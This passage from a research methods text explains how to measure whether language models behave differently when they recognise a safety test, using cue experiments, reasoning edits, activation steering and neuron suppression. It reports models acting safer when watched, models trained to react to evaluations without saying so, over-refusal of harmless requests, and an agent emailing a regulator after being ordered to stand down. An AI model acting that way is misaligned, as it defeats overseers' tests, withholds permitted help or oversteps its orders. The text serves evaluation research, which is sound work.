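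A model that refuses nearly everything will look safe, so refusals of harmless tasks need to be checked separately. XSTest includes harmless questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues gave these questions to their models, and Claude 3 Haiku refused 60%, o3-mini 30%, and the others no more than 15%. AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation with these refusals (−0.01 across 17 models), which is some evidence that blanket refusal does not explain the high scores.

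XSTest's questions are too short to test whether a model can finish a long job. The closest evidence is a test of customer-service tasks. If incompetence inflated AgentHarm scores, models that succeeded at those tasks should have scored as less safe. The correlation was −0.23 after adjustment for knowledge, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.23, so the data are too imprecise to tell whether incompetence inflated the scores.

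### Finding the model's instructed range

Another check is to ask the model to behave well, then ask it to behave badly, and see where its default behaviour lies between the two. The position is:

**position = (default − bad) / (good − bad)**

A hypothetical model scores 0.20 when told to behave badly, 0.60 by default and 0.90 when told to behave well, so its position is 0.40/0.70 = 0.57. A second model has the same default score, but its instructed scores are 0.50 and 0.65, so its position is 0.10/0.15 = 0.67. The second result is much less reliable because an error of 0.03 in the default score changes the second model's position by 0.20 and the first's by only 0.04.

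*BELLS* (2024) used 200 records of MACHIAVELLI play, half from a prompt that encouraged ethical actions and half from one that pushed for as many unethical actions as possible. The records were for testing safeguards rather than measuring default behavior.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested intermediate levels of instruction as well as the extremes. They gave twelve models seven system prompts for each of four traits, from −3 (extreme bias in one direction) to +3 (extreme bias in the other), and also ran the models with no system prompt. They estimated each model's propensity from its choices and placed all the results on one scale. On risk, where negative values mean recklessness, the default score was −2.79 for Llama 3.2 and −1.34 for GPT-4o. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes one general set of traits for many kinds of task, so that models' trait scores remain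 comparable.

A narrow range may mean that the model cannot follow the instruction or that it resists it. Resisting an instruction to behave badly is usually a good sign. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 stayed on the cautious side even when told to answer questions beyond its knowledge, but they could not tell which explanation was true.

For a harmless trait, a preference for red or blue, the correlation between instructed and measured levels was at least 0.92 for every model. A reasoning version of Qwen 3 4B reached 0.97 on colour but only 0.41 on risk, so it could follow graded instructions in general but may still have had trouble with instructions about risk.

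### Obedience as part of good conduct

Removing the effect of instructions can seem unreasonable. Companies deploy models with system prompts, and following reasonable instructions from a legitimate principal (a person or organisation on whose behalf the model acts) is part of behaving well. A bank's chatbot that keeps customers' details private because the bank told it to has done its job. On this view, a benchmark that leaves out the bank's rule penalises models for relying on guidance they will have when deployed.

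Obedience is valuable, as the objection says, but that is a reason to report it as a separate score. A bank that always states the privacy rule needs to know how well the model follows it, while a small firm that forgets to state the rule needs the score without it. The third score, under an instruction to satisfy every request, matters to customers because the skill that makes a model follow the bank's privacy rule can also make it follow an order to break it. In MASK's pressure prompts, too, the lie often serves whoever assigned the model's role and misleads someone else. If the three scores were averaged, strong obedience to good instructions could conceal equally strong obedience to bad ones.

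## Changing only the signs of a test

To find out whether a model behaves differently because a prompt looks like a test, a benchmark builder has to change only the evaluation cues, which are features of the prompt or environment that suggest a test. The rules, role and request must stay the same. Adding or dropping a rule, for example, would change the model's task. A cue can be an open statement, such as "this is a safety evaluation", or a detail the model has to notice, such as a customer called John Doe.

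### The paired design

The experiment compares a model with itself:

1. Fix the task, including the request, the available tools and the answer format.
2. Write two versions of the prompt, c₁ with the cue and c₂ without it.
3. Run the model several times on each version, in separate sessions, because the same prompt can produce different answers.
4. Score the answers, average them for each item and version, subtract, and average the differences over all items.

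With S(c) as the average score under version c, the result is the cue effect:

**cue effect = S(c₁) − S(c₂)**

Nayan and colleagues call the size of this difference, without its sign, the "safety validity gap":

**safety validity gap = |S(c₁) − S(c₂)|**

The gap is useful for finding benchmarks that depend heavily on a cue, but it doesn't show the direction of the effect. Suppose a test cue raises model A's refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 70% and lowers model B's from 70% to 60%. Both have a gap of 10 points, but a recognisable test makes A look safer than it is and B look less safe. The gap also can't be negative, so chance differences don't cancel out when averaged across models. If chance alone gives each model's difference a standard deviation of 4 points, the average gap over many models will be about 3 points even when the cue has no effect. Nayan and colleagues therefore recommend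 reporting the signed difference as well.

Because every item appears in both versions, only the items on which the answer changes carry information about the cue. Suppose a model answers 200 items once in each version. It refuses 25 of them only with the cue and 15 only without it, so the cue effect is (25 − 15)/200, or 5 points. McNemar's test compares this split with 40 tosses of a fair coin, which come out at least this uneven about 15% of the time. The shift could easily be chance. With D as the share of items whose answer changes and Δ as the true cue effect, a builder who wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs roughly this many items:

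**n ≈ 7.85 × D / Δ²**

For D = 0.2 and Δ = 0.05, that is about 630 items.

The cue effect is not the same as e, the shift in a model's score when it recognises a test. If the cue changes only the probability of recognition, from r₂ to r₁, the formula score = d + r × e gives:

**cue effect = (r₁ − r₂) × e**

Suppose a model already recognises the test on 70% of occasions, an added cue raises this to 90%, and e is 0.20. The cue effect is only 0.04, although recognition was already adding 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14 to the ordinary score. A model that always recognises the test without the added cue shows no cue effect, however much recognition changes its behaviour. The builder therefore has to measure recognition in both versions before treating a small cue effect as reassuring.

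### Keeping the comparison fair

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, set out a protocol and tried it on 20 requests, which range from bomb-making instructions to a plot summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. Each request has two paraphrases, and each paraphrase appears with three different introductions, which present it as part of an internal safety evaluation, a message from a user in a live interaction, or a standalone request. The rest of the prompt stays the same. The model answers each prompt seven times, once deterministically and six times with random sampling, which makes 20 × 2 × 3 × 7 = 840 answers per model.

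The paraphrases show how much the answers change when the wording changes but the meaning does not. A cue effect no larger than that may be ordinary sensitivity to wording. The comparison works only if both paraphrases ask for the same thing, so a judge model rated each pair for equivalence from 1 to 5, and every pair scored 4 or 5. Burnat and Davidson have left the comparison of cue and paraphrase effects, and a human check of the pairs, to a larger study.

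Repeated sampling reduces the noise within each request, but it does not make 20 requests equivalent to 140. One model gave 29 of its 48 harmful answers to a single request. The right unit for significance tests is therefore the request, not the answer.

The builder also has to run harmless requests both with and without the cue. If a test cue makes a model refuse recipes as well as bomb-making instructions, it has made the model more cautious in general, not more careful about harm. Nayan and colleagues used 120 harmless prompts as a control, but kept their text identical in every condition, so the control can't show what their cues do to harmless requests. It does show that their scoring pipeline adds very little noise, since the measured rate moved by 0.0014 on average and by at most 0.0083, or one prompt in 120.

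The items should also come in both benchmark format and casual wording, as in Devbunova's experiment, because an added cue can change little if the format already reveals that an item is a test.

A study with many models and cues will find some effects by chance. Among 140 comparisons with a 5% threshold, about seven will look significant even if no cue has an effect. Holm's correction limits the risk of even one false positive. With 24 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/24, the next below 0.05/23, and so on until one fails. Nayan and colleagues used a more lenient method, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results.

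Scoring needs as much care as the prompts. A keyword rule that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" misses refusals that are phrased differently, and it can count an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal. When Nayan and colleagues scored the same experiment with keywords and with a judge model, they found one significant effect with keywords and 21 with the judge. The judge should not see the cue, or it may score identical answers differently in the two versions.

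The wording of the judge's prompt can also change the result. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the prompt without changing its meaning shifted the measured rate of harmful answers by 10.8 points on average, which is larger than many cue effects. Using the same judge prompt for both versions of the test removes the error they share, but a cue can also change the style of the answers and therefore the kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

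### "This is real" and "you will be graded"

Nayan and colleagues ran two framing experiments. In one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, received 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as either real or hypothetical. It gave a hard refusal to 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. Changes from refusal to compliance outnumbered the reverse by about two to one, but total compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, which rose from 72.1% to 77.6%. The experiment shows that the framing changed the model's answers, but because about three quarters of them were ambiguous, it doesn't show how much more harm they would do.

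Calling a task hypothetical is also a doubtful way to suggest a test, because a model can believe that a user is real and still see less danger in a made-up scenario. The model's reasoning fits this explanation. Signs that it was thinking about a hypothetical situation rose from 12.0% to 23.3% of cases, while signs of evaluation awareness rose only from 1.7% to 3.9%.

The larger experiment gave 35 models harmful requests from HarmBench, each in its original form and under four framings. The table shows average compliance, so lower figures mean safer behavior.

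| Framing | Judge model | Change from original, in points | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.0% | – | 17.9% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% | −5.8 | 17.3% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% | −4.8 | 17.4% |
| Academic | 18.1% | +0.1 | 18.1% |
| "Structured deception" | 18.1% | +0.1 | 19.6% |

Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 differed significantly from the original. A hypothetical framing raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30.1 points, and the real or graded framings lowered compliance in individual models by up to 44.3 points. Average compliance barely changed under the academic and "structured deception" framings, so any large rises in some models must have been offset by falls in others.

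The graded and real framings both lowered compliance by about five points. If the graded framing worked by making models think of a test, the real framing should have had the opposite effect. A builder who compared the graded framing only with the original would report a cue effect of 4.8 points and might attribute it to evaluation awareness, while one who compared it with the real framing would find a difference of 1.0 point and might conclude that awareness hardly matters.

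A likely explanation is that both sentences imply that the model's answer has consequences, because either a grader will record it or a real person will act on it. Extra text alone doesn't explain the shift, since the academic framing also changed the prompt but didn't move the average. The experiment therefore shows that the models respond to apparent stakes, but it can't show how much of the graded effect, if any, comes from recognising a test.

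It is unclear how these effects relate to test recognition. According to the abstract, the study's one significant correlation (−0.79) means that models better at detecting tests are less resistant to framing, but according to the results section, it means that the best detectors are the least swayed. If the results section is right, the models that recognise tests most often would also have the smallest cue effects.

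### Why a neutral version matters

Burnat and Davidson use three introductions to separate the effect of test wording from the effect of deployment wording. The table shows the differences in refusal rates, in percentage points, for five instruction-tuned models. The last column is the sum of the other two.

| Model | Evaluation minus deployment | Deployment minus neutral | Evaluation minus neutral |
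|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-Instruct 7B | +4.3 | +7.5 | +11.8 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 24B | −15.0 | +11.4 | −3.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −8.9 | +5.7 | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −19.6 | +24.6 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −7.1 | +3.9 | −3.2 |

Four of the models were less cautious under the evaluation wording than under the deployment wording. Comparison with the neutral version suggests that, for most of them, this was because the deployment wording made them more cautious. Llama 3.1 8B refused slightly more under the evaluation wording than under the neutral one. Its difference of −19.6 points between evaluation and deployment arose because it refused far more when the prompt mentioned a live user. As in the HarmBench experiment, telling a model that a situation is real strongly affects its behavior.

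Training can also reverse the effect. The base version of OLMo-3, before it learned to follow instructions, refused 10.7 points less often under the evaluation wording than under the deployment wording. Further training raised refusals by 33.6 points under the evaluation wording and 18.6 points under the deployment wording. Burnat and Davidson suggest that the training data may have linked the evaluation wording with refusals, though they did not examine the data. Two models of similar capability can therefore respond to the same cue in opposite ways because their developers trained them differently.

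These figures are rough because the test used only 20 requests. Burnat and Davidson estimate that confirming OLMo's difference of 4.3 points would take 884 items. The contrast between models also depends on the judge. The original judge model assessed whether an answer helped with the harmful request. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, marked some refusals as unsafe because they named the dangerous topic. Under Llama Guard's labels for harmful answers, OLMo still behaved more safely with the evaluation wording, but only one of the other four models differed significantly from OLMo.

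### Taking an explicit cue apart

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, used a graded series of cues to separate the effect of testing from that of monitoring alone. They gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The baseline prompt contained only "You are a helpful AI assistant", and four other prompts each added a note. The table gives the average change in refusals from the baseline, in percentage points.

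| Added note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged for service quality | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged and reviewed by the AI safety team | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A configuration tag names a red-team safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal AI safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The most explicit note raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, and 23 of the increases remained significant after Holm's correction. The exception was Gemma-3-27B in Telugu, which already refused 91.5% of the harmful requests. A model near the top of the scale can show a small cue effect because its score can't rise much further.

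The logging notes are more informative than the largest figure. Both state that someone is recording the model's answers, and neither contains the word "test" or "evaluation". Mentioning the safety team raised refusals by another 4.6 points (95% interval 3.6 to 5.7). This comparison removes the effect of being recorded, but it doesn't isolate recognition of a test, because the note also reminds the model of its rules by stating that the team checks compliance with usage policies.

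The note about a formal evaluation reveals even more. It says that reviewers are testing whether the model complies with harmful requests, and that "unsafe responses are recorded as safety failures". This states the scoring rule, so the model doesn't have to guess which answer is wanted. The 13.8 points therefore combine the effects of recognizing a test, knowing the wanted answer and being warned about the consequences of a wrong one.

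The harmless requests show how selective the added caution was. Models rarely refused these requests before the change, so odds (refusals divided by other answers) give a fairer comparison than the rises of 3.9 percentage points for harmless requests and 13.8 for harmful ones. In Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.8% to 9.1%, which roughly doubles the odds, while the odds of refusing a harmful request rose by a factor of 2.35. Garg and colleagues describe this as generalised caution. Qwen3-32B was more selective, with odds rising by a factor of 1.86 for harmless requests and 3.45 for harmful ones.

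A cue can also distort comparisons within one model. Without a note, Qwen2.5-72B refused 75.9% of the harmful requests in English but only 59.8% of them in Tamil. With the most explicit note, it refused 84.4% in English and 78.4% in Tamil, so the gap shrank from 16.1 points to 6.0. A developer who relied on a recognisable safety test could miss most of the model's weakness in Tamil.

Other models respond to an explicit cue in the opposite direction. In an unreviewed draft, *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, Jonnalagadda (2026) tested a note saying that this is an evaluation and that safety researchers will review the response and compare it with deployment behaviour. On prompts from alignment tests, the note raised refusals by 5.4 points in Qwen3-235B and lowered them by 6.7 points in Claude Opus 4.7. The other four models showed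 no detectable shift.

The mention of deployment behaviour could encourage a model to comply, since it suggests answering as usual. To check this, Jonnalagadda tested each of the note's three claims separately. None had a detectable effect, although their estimated effects added up to roughly that of the full note. The two models' opposite responses therefore can't be attributed to any one phrase.

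On a broader mixture of prompts, the full note had almost no average effect in any of the six models. Many everyday requests give a model no reason to refuse, with or without a cue. To measure a cue effect, a test builder needs items on which the model could plausibly either comply or refuse, and should report results for each kind of item separately.

### Choosing the cues

An explicit statement that the prompt is a test is easy to insert and hard for the model to miss, and it leaves the request unchanged. It is a good way to find out whether a model can react to the idea of a test. But most benchmark prompts contain no such statement, and a model may react differently to one than to its own suspicion. An explicit cue should specify the kind of test, because Zhuang and Aranguri found that compliance rates differ greatly between supposed tests of ability and supposed tests of boundaries.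 It should not identify which answers count as failures.

Natural cues are the features that show a real benchmark item is a test, such as placeholder names, tidy scenarios and scoring formats. In an invented example, an agent sorts a company's email. The test-like version has a customer called John Doe, three emails, one of which reveals a fraud, and an instruction to end with "Decision: A or B". The realistic version uses ordinary names, places the fraud email among thirty others, and lets the agent reply in its own words. These cues probably have a smaller effect than an announcement, but their effect is closer to what happens in an actual benchmark.

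Changing all the cues at once would not show which ones mattered. Eight cues, each present or absent, give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, too many to run for every item. The builder can instead toss a coin to decide whether each cue appears in each prompt. To estimate the effect of placeholder names, the builder then subtracts the average score of prompts without them from the average score of prompts with them.

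Each version also needs a measure of whether the model recognises it as a test, because a cue may change behaviour without prompting that recognition. *Decomposing and Measuring Evaluation Awareness* (2026), by Changling Li, Terry Zhang and colleagues, separates recognising an evaluation from the tendency to act on that recognition. According to Garg and colleagues, it also found that models are more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations. If so, a cue's effect on a mathematics benchmark is a poor guide to its effect on a test of disposition.

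Natural cues are harder to change without changing the task. If the realistic version has thirty emails instead of three, a weaker model may overlook the fraud. The builder can use the same number of emails in both versions, or ask the model in a separate session whether any of them reveals a fraud. Free replies and lettered choices may also need different scoring rules, which could themselves create a difference in scores.

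Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, ran into this problem with automated audits, in which one model invents a scenario to test another model. They revised each step of the scenario to make it look more like real use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the revised audits as more realistic than genuine transcripts in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%. But the revised audits followed their original instructions less closely and were longer, more gradual and less blunt.

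Concerning behaviour rose in three of the four models and fell in GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier misconduct involved drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, after it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The realistic audits never combined these conditions. The fall in its score therefore reflects a change in the situations it faced, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to the change in cues.

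Comparing existing prompts that differ in how test-like they are can't replace a paired experiment either. Jonnalagadda found that six models refused prompts labeled "test" 7.5 to 13.0 points more often than prompts labeled "deployment", with no cue added to either group. The labels came with the prompt collection, and the two groups also differ in topic and in how harmful the requests are, so the result is only a correlation.

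Some cues are part of the task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that developers probably don't yet give to models. A well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test in such a scenario, however ordinary the names and emails look. Removing the other cues can still show their effects, but models will still sometimes recognize the "no cue" version as a test.

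Using several wordings of each cue is safer than using one, especially when comparing cue effects across capability. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) varied only the deployment wording, keeping the task and the test wording the same. When the deployment wording described an agent partway through a live task, a measure based on the models' activations rose with size, from 0.170 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.217 at 7 billion. When it described a private everyday chat, the same measure fell from 0.242 to 0.188. The measure reflects internal signals, not behaviour, but its trend with capability reversed when one sentence changed, which is a reason to average over many wordings.

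Burnat and Davidson also recommend choosing the wording at random and replacing it from time to time. Otherwise, a developer could train a model to behave consistently under published cues while it still reacted to other cues.

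## Intervening on the model's reasoning and activations

A cue experiment changes the prompt, so it can't show that a model behaved differently because it recognised a test. Researchers can instead keep the prompt fixed and change the model's recognition of the test by editing its written reasoning or altering its activations while it runs.

### Comparing runs that mention a test

A simpler approach is to run a model many times on harmful requests and compare the runs that mention a test with those that don't. Aranguri and Bloom (2026), of the AI company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), did this in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*. About 3–6% of their runs mentioned a test, according to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a later study that used the same judge prompt. Refusal rates were 3 to 18 percentage points higher in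 those runs than in the others.

This gap is only a correlation, because a blatant request can both provoke a refusal and look like a test. Suppose a model is given two requests 100 times each. It refuses the blatant one 90% of the time and mentions a test in 40 runs, and it refuses the milder one 20% of the time and mentions a test in 10 runs. Suppose also that mentioning a test doesn't change the refusal rate for either request. The 50 runs with a mention then contain 36 + 2 = 38 refusals (76%), and the 150 without one contain 54 + 18 = 72 (48%). The 28-point gap arises only because the blatant request accounts for 40 of the 50 runs with a mention but 60 of the 150 without one.

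*Tracing eval awareness emergence* therefore compared runs on the same question. In OLMo 3.1, the difference in refusals varied widely across training checkpoints. Even this comparison doesn't establish causation, because a run that is already likely to end in a refusal may be more likely to include a remark about the user testing the model's limits.

The effect on the overall score may also be small. If the whole gap were causal, it would raise the measured refusal rate by about 1.1 points (0.06 × 18), based on the largest figures. The effect could be larger in frontier models that mention tests more often, and this calculation leaves out cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so.

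### Inserting and removing the thought

Researchers can test whether a model's remark about being tested itself affects the answer by inserting one into the model's reasoning. They take reasoning that doesn't mention a test, add a sentence such as "The user might be testing me", and let the model continue. In a control run, they insert an unrelated sentence at the same point, since any interruption might change the answer.

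To test removal, researchers start with reasoning that contains the remark. They cut the text just before the remark or just after it, and sample new continuations from each point. If the remark raises refusals, the model should refuse more often when the remark is kept.

Aranguri and Bloom applied this removal design to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight reasoning model, using FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests about national security and public safety. Aranguri reports in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* that the remarks caused more refusals. The 3 to 18 points come from comparing ordinary runs, so they don't measure the size of this causal effect.

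Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a causal test in their 2025 study of training models not to scheme. The test is useful evidence because it measured covert misbehaviour rather than simply refusal of a harmful request. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that awareness of the evaluation reduced this misbehaviour.

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) tested eight open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, on four 500-item benchmarks covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They inserted remarks, removed them, and compared unedited runs on the same prompts. They measured the change in the distribution of answers with Cohen's ω, for which 0.1 is conventionally a small effect, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

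| Comparison | Effect size, all models pooled |
|---|---|
| Remark inserted a third of the way through the reasoning | at most 0.06 |
| Remark removed | at most 0.12 |
| Unedited runs with and without a remark | at most 0.31 |
| Remark inserted at the start, political opinions | 0.27 |

The largest difference between unedited runs was only 3.7 percentage points. On the alignment benchmark, where misconduct would help the model reach a goal, the answers hardly changed under any design. Knecht and colleagues concluded that these models rarely change their behaviour as a result of noticing a test and saying so.

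### Why the two studies disagree

Knecht and colleagues point out that the opposing causal result comes from one model and one benchmark. The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because they also tested Kimi K2.5 and found almost no effect on safety. However, their safety and alignment benchmarks elicited little bad behaviour even without a remark, so adding one could not improve the scores much. FORTRESS uses adversarially worded requests, which may leave more room for refusals to rise.

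They also suggest that a remark often follows the decision instead of causing it. On the political questions, a remark inserted at the start of the reasoning moved 11.3% of answers towards a noncommittal position, but one inserted a third of the way through had almost no effect (ω = 0.01). This is consistent with the model settling on its answer early. An early suspicion can therefore influence the answer, and a remark inserted later may miss the period when recognition has the most effect.

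Pooling results across models hides some of the effects. In GPT-OSS-120B, the remarks moved political answers to the left by 26.1 points, while other models that changed became more noncommittal. Most of the effect on safety came from Qwen3-32B, the model in which Zhuang and Aranguri also found a causal effect. Their result suggests that wording matters too, because remarks about testing the model's ability affected refusals differently from remarks about testing its boundaries. Testing a few general-purpose sentences may therefore understate the effect of the specific suspicions that models write themselves.

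Another problem with removal is that the model may write the remark again. Zhuang and Aranguri tried to repeat the Kimi experiment on Qwen3-32B, using 44 requests. When they cut off the reasoning just before the remark, 66% of the continuations made the same kind of remark later, usually within a few sentences, so they were mostly comparing an early remark with a slightly later one. Knecht and colleagues resampled until the continuation contained no such remark, but often reached their limit of 20 attempts. Continuations without the remark may also be unusual in other ways.

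Deleting the sentence may not remove the suspicion either. At each point in Kimi's reasoning, Aranguri calculated the probability that the model would next write "The user might be testing". Whether a run mentioned a test explained only 0.4% of the variation in this probability, compared with 24.9% for whether the prompt ever led to such a remark. This suggests that runs with and without a remark differ little in their underlying suspicion, although Aranguri notes that the written statement may still affect what follows. Editing the reasoning therefore estimates the effect of stating a suspicion, which can be much smaller than e, the full effect of recognising a test.

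In models trained to react to tests, a large effect on behaviour can remain after mentions of a test are removed from their reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use more Python type hints (notes on the kind of data a piece of code expects) when a prompt looked like an evaluation. Resampling the reasoning removed every detected mention of a test, but type hint use was still higher in tests, by 7.0 percentage points in a Nemotron model and 65.3 in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. Because the models were deliberately trained to behave this way, the results show that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour even when its reasoning doesn't mention the test, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

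Jonnalagadda found a similar separation after adding an explicit evaluation note to prompts for Qwen3-235B. At first, refusals seemed to rise 22.2 points more on prompts where the note also made the model start mentioning a test. In a preplanned replication on new prompts, the difference was −1.7 points, with an interval from −17.5 to 13.9. Refusals still rose by 21.7 points on prompts where the note did not make the model start mentioning a test, so the model's written remarks about a test didn't explain the note's effect.

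These results suggest that inserting a suspicion of being tested into a model's reasoning can make some models refuse some requests more often, but the average effect across current open-weight models appears small. Recognizing a test could still affect a model's behavior even when inserting a written suspicion does not.

### Steering away from a suspicion of testing

Steering acts on activations, so it can affect a suspicion that the model never writes down. Researchers take a probe direction that separates tests from real use and add a multiple of it to the activations in one or more layers:

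**new activations = old activations + α × v**

Here v is the direction towards "test", and α sets the steering strength. A positive α should make the model treat the prompt as more test-like, and a negative α should make it treat the prompt as less test-like. In the earlier two-number example, the direction was (0.6, 0.8) and a prompt had activations (4, 5). Steering with α = −5 changes the activations to (1, 1) and lowers the probe score from 6.4 to 1.4.

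Such directions influence what models write. When Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards "test", the average score for stated awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. Steering the other way often made no visible difference because the score was already close to zero. At some layers and strengths, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers, so stronger steering is not always more informative.

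Steering a model's test awareness affects safety differently in different models. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, found an activation direction for test awareness and steered models both ways along it. According to Jonnalagadda, models differed in how much their compliance changed and in whether it rose or fell. A builder therefore can't correct one model's score by subtracting the effect measured in another.

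It is hard to check whether steering worked when nobody knows how the model would have behaved without recognising the test. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a model to behave differently under test. They trained it on synthetic documents to believe that it should use type hints when it is being evaluated, as UK AISI's *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* explains. Steering then made its coding during evaluations more like its coding in deployment, even when the prompt contained an evaluation cue.

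Using type hints makes the result easier to interpret, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that merely weakened refusals would also remove type hints. But the training also gave this model an unusually direct link between recognising an evaluation and changing its behaviour. The result shows that steering can work when such a link exists. It remains unclear whether the same vector would isolate recognition in a model that learned to recognise evaluations without this training.

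There is reason to doubt that it does. Zhuang and Aranguri applied the same kind of vector to Qwen3-32B. Among aware runs, steering towards "test" cut the share that mentioned only a test of safety limits from 43.9% to 19.4%, while other suspicions became more common. The vector changed the kind of test the model suspected, and that can itself affect whether it refuses.

### Anthropic's steering tests

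Anthropic has used similar interventions on its own models. Its researchers looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for features (patterns in the activations that correspond to a recognisable concept) that became stronger during alignment training. Many of these features concerned evaluation, fakeness or fiction. Hobbhahn reports that suppressing some of them, such as one for "fake or suspicious content", sharply reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested and increased misaligned behaviour.

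He sees this as what one would expect if the feature had been causing the better behaviour. That is a reasonable interpretation, but a feature for suspicious content might also help the model notice, for example, a fraudulent request from a real user. Suppressing it could then increase harmful behaviour whether or not the model recognised a test.

A later Anthropic system card, apparently the one for Claude Opus 4.6, provides a better control. According to the passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic suppressed several directions related to evaluation awareness. Suppressing one of them, labelled "Testing vs. Conversation", reduced stated awareness and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing the other directions, or random ones, had much smaller effects on both.

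The results with random directions make it unlikely that just any disturbance of this size would have produced the increase, but they don't explain why only one of the awareness directions had a marked effect. The card reports that the steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without steering, though more than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These comparisons give a sense of the effect's scale, but comparing the models' dispositions fairly would require applying the same intervention to all of them.

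### Suppressing individual neurons

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assumption behind all these experiments. Researchers who steer a model away from evaluation awareness usually assume that any change in safety happens because awareness fell. But the steering direction may also contain part of the model's refusal mechanism, so steering could lower refusals directly.

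They studied QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and three training checkpoints of OLMo 3. Each model has about 1.77 million neurons of the kind they examined. A neuron has an activation, and multiplies it by a fixed list of weights to produce its contribution to the layer's output. The experiment had four steps:

1. A judge model found the sentences in the reasoning that mentioned a test.
2. For every neuron, the researchers compared its average activation in those sentences with its average elsewhere in the same reasoning, divided by the standard deviation.
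3. They selected the neurons with the largest differences in either direction.
4. While the model answered new requests, they held each selected neuron at its average value from text that didn't mention a test.

Depending on the model and benchmark, 12.6% to 51.8% of runs mentioned a test. Suppressing 5,000 selected neurons, fewer than 0.3% of the total, reduced that share to at most 1.4%. Suppressing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Suppressing the selected neurons also worked on benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find them.

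Refusals also fell. The table compares neuron suppression in QwQ-32B with ordinary steering based on Hua and colleagues' prompts. Besides AgentHarm, the researchers used SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests.

| Benchmark | Intervention | Runs mentioning a test | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | None | 14.0% | 31.0% |
| AgentHarm | Steering | 11.0% | 23.1% |
| AgentHarm | 10,000 neurons suppressed | 1.5% | 22.3% |
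| SORRY-Bench | None | 9.2% | 59.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | Steering | 3.5% | 51.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | 20,000 neurons suppressed | 0.0% | 50.4% |

On AgentHarm, both interventions lowered refusals by about eight points, but steering removed only about a fifth of the mentions of testing, a change that could be due to chance. Suppressing just 1,000 neurons significantly reduced mentions but barely changed refusals. The size of the drop in refusals therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much awareness an intervention removed.

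Feng and colleagues then looked at SORRY-Bench questions where the model didn't mention a test either before or after suppression. Suppressing 30,000 neurons lowered refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while suppressing random neurons lowered them to 54.5%. The loss of remarks about testing can't explain this fall, because the model hadn't made any on these questions. The model may have become less suspicious without saying so, or the neurons may have affected refusal directly.

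### Separating awareness from refusal

To measure the direct effect, Feng and colleagues first estimated a refusal direction in each layer. They subtracted the average activations for prompts the model nearly always answered from those for prompts it nearly always refused. Then they repeated the neuron suppression but left the output along this direction unchanged. If Δ is the change that suppression makes to a layer's output, and r is the refusal direction with length 1, the permitted change is:

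**Δ − (Δ · r)r**

For example, if r is (0, 1) and suppression would change the output by (−3, −4), the permitted change is (−3, 0). The intervention still removes the signals associated with mentioning a test, but it no longer pushes this layer's output away from refusal.

Suppressing 10,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on SORRY-Bench from 59.7% to 54.0%. When the researchers preserved the refusal component, the rate was 57.3%, so more than half of the fall disappeared. They divided the rest of the fall according to whether the original run mentioned a test. The table gives each part's share of the total, with 95% intervals in brackets.

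| Neurons suppressed | Fall in refusals | Runs that had mentioned a test | Runs that had not | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
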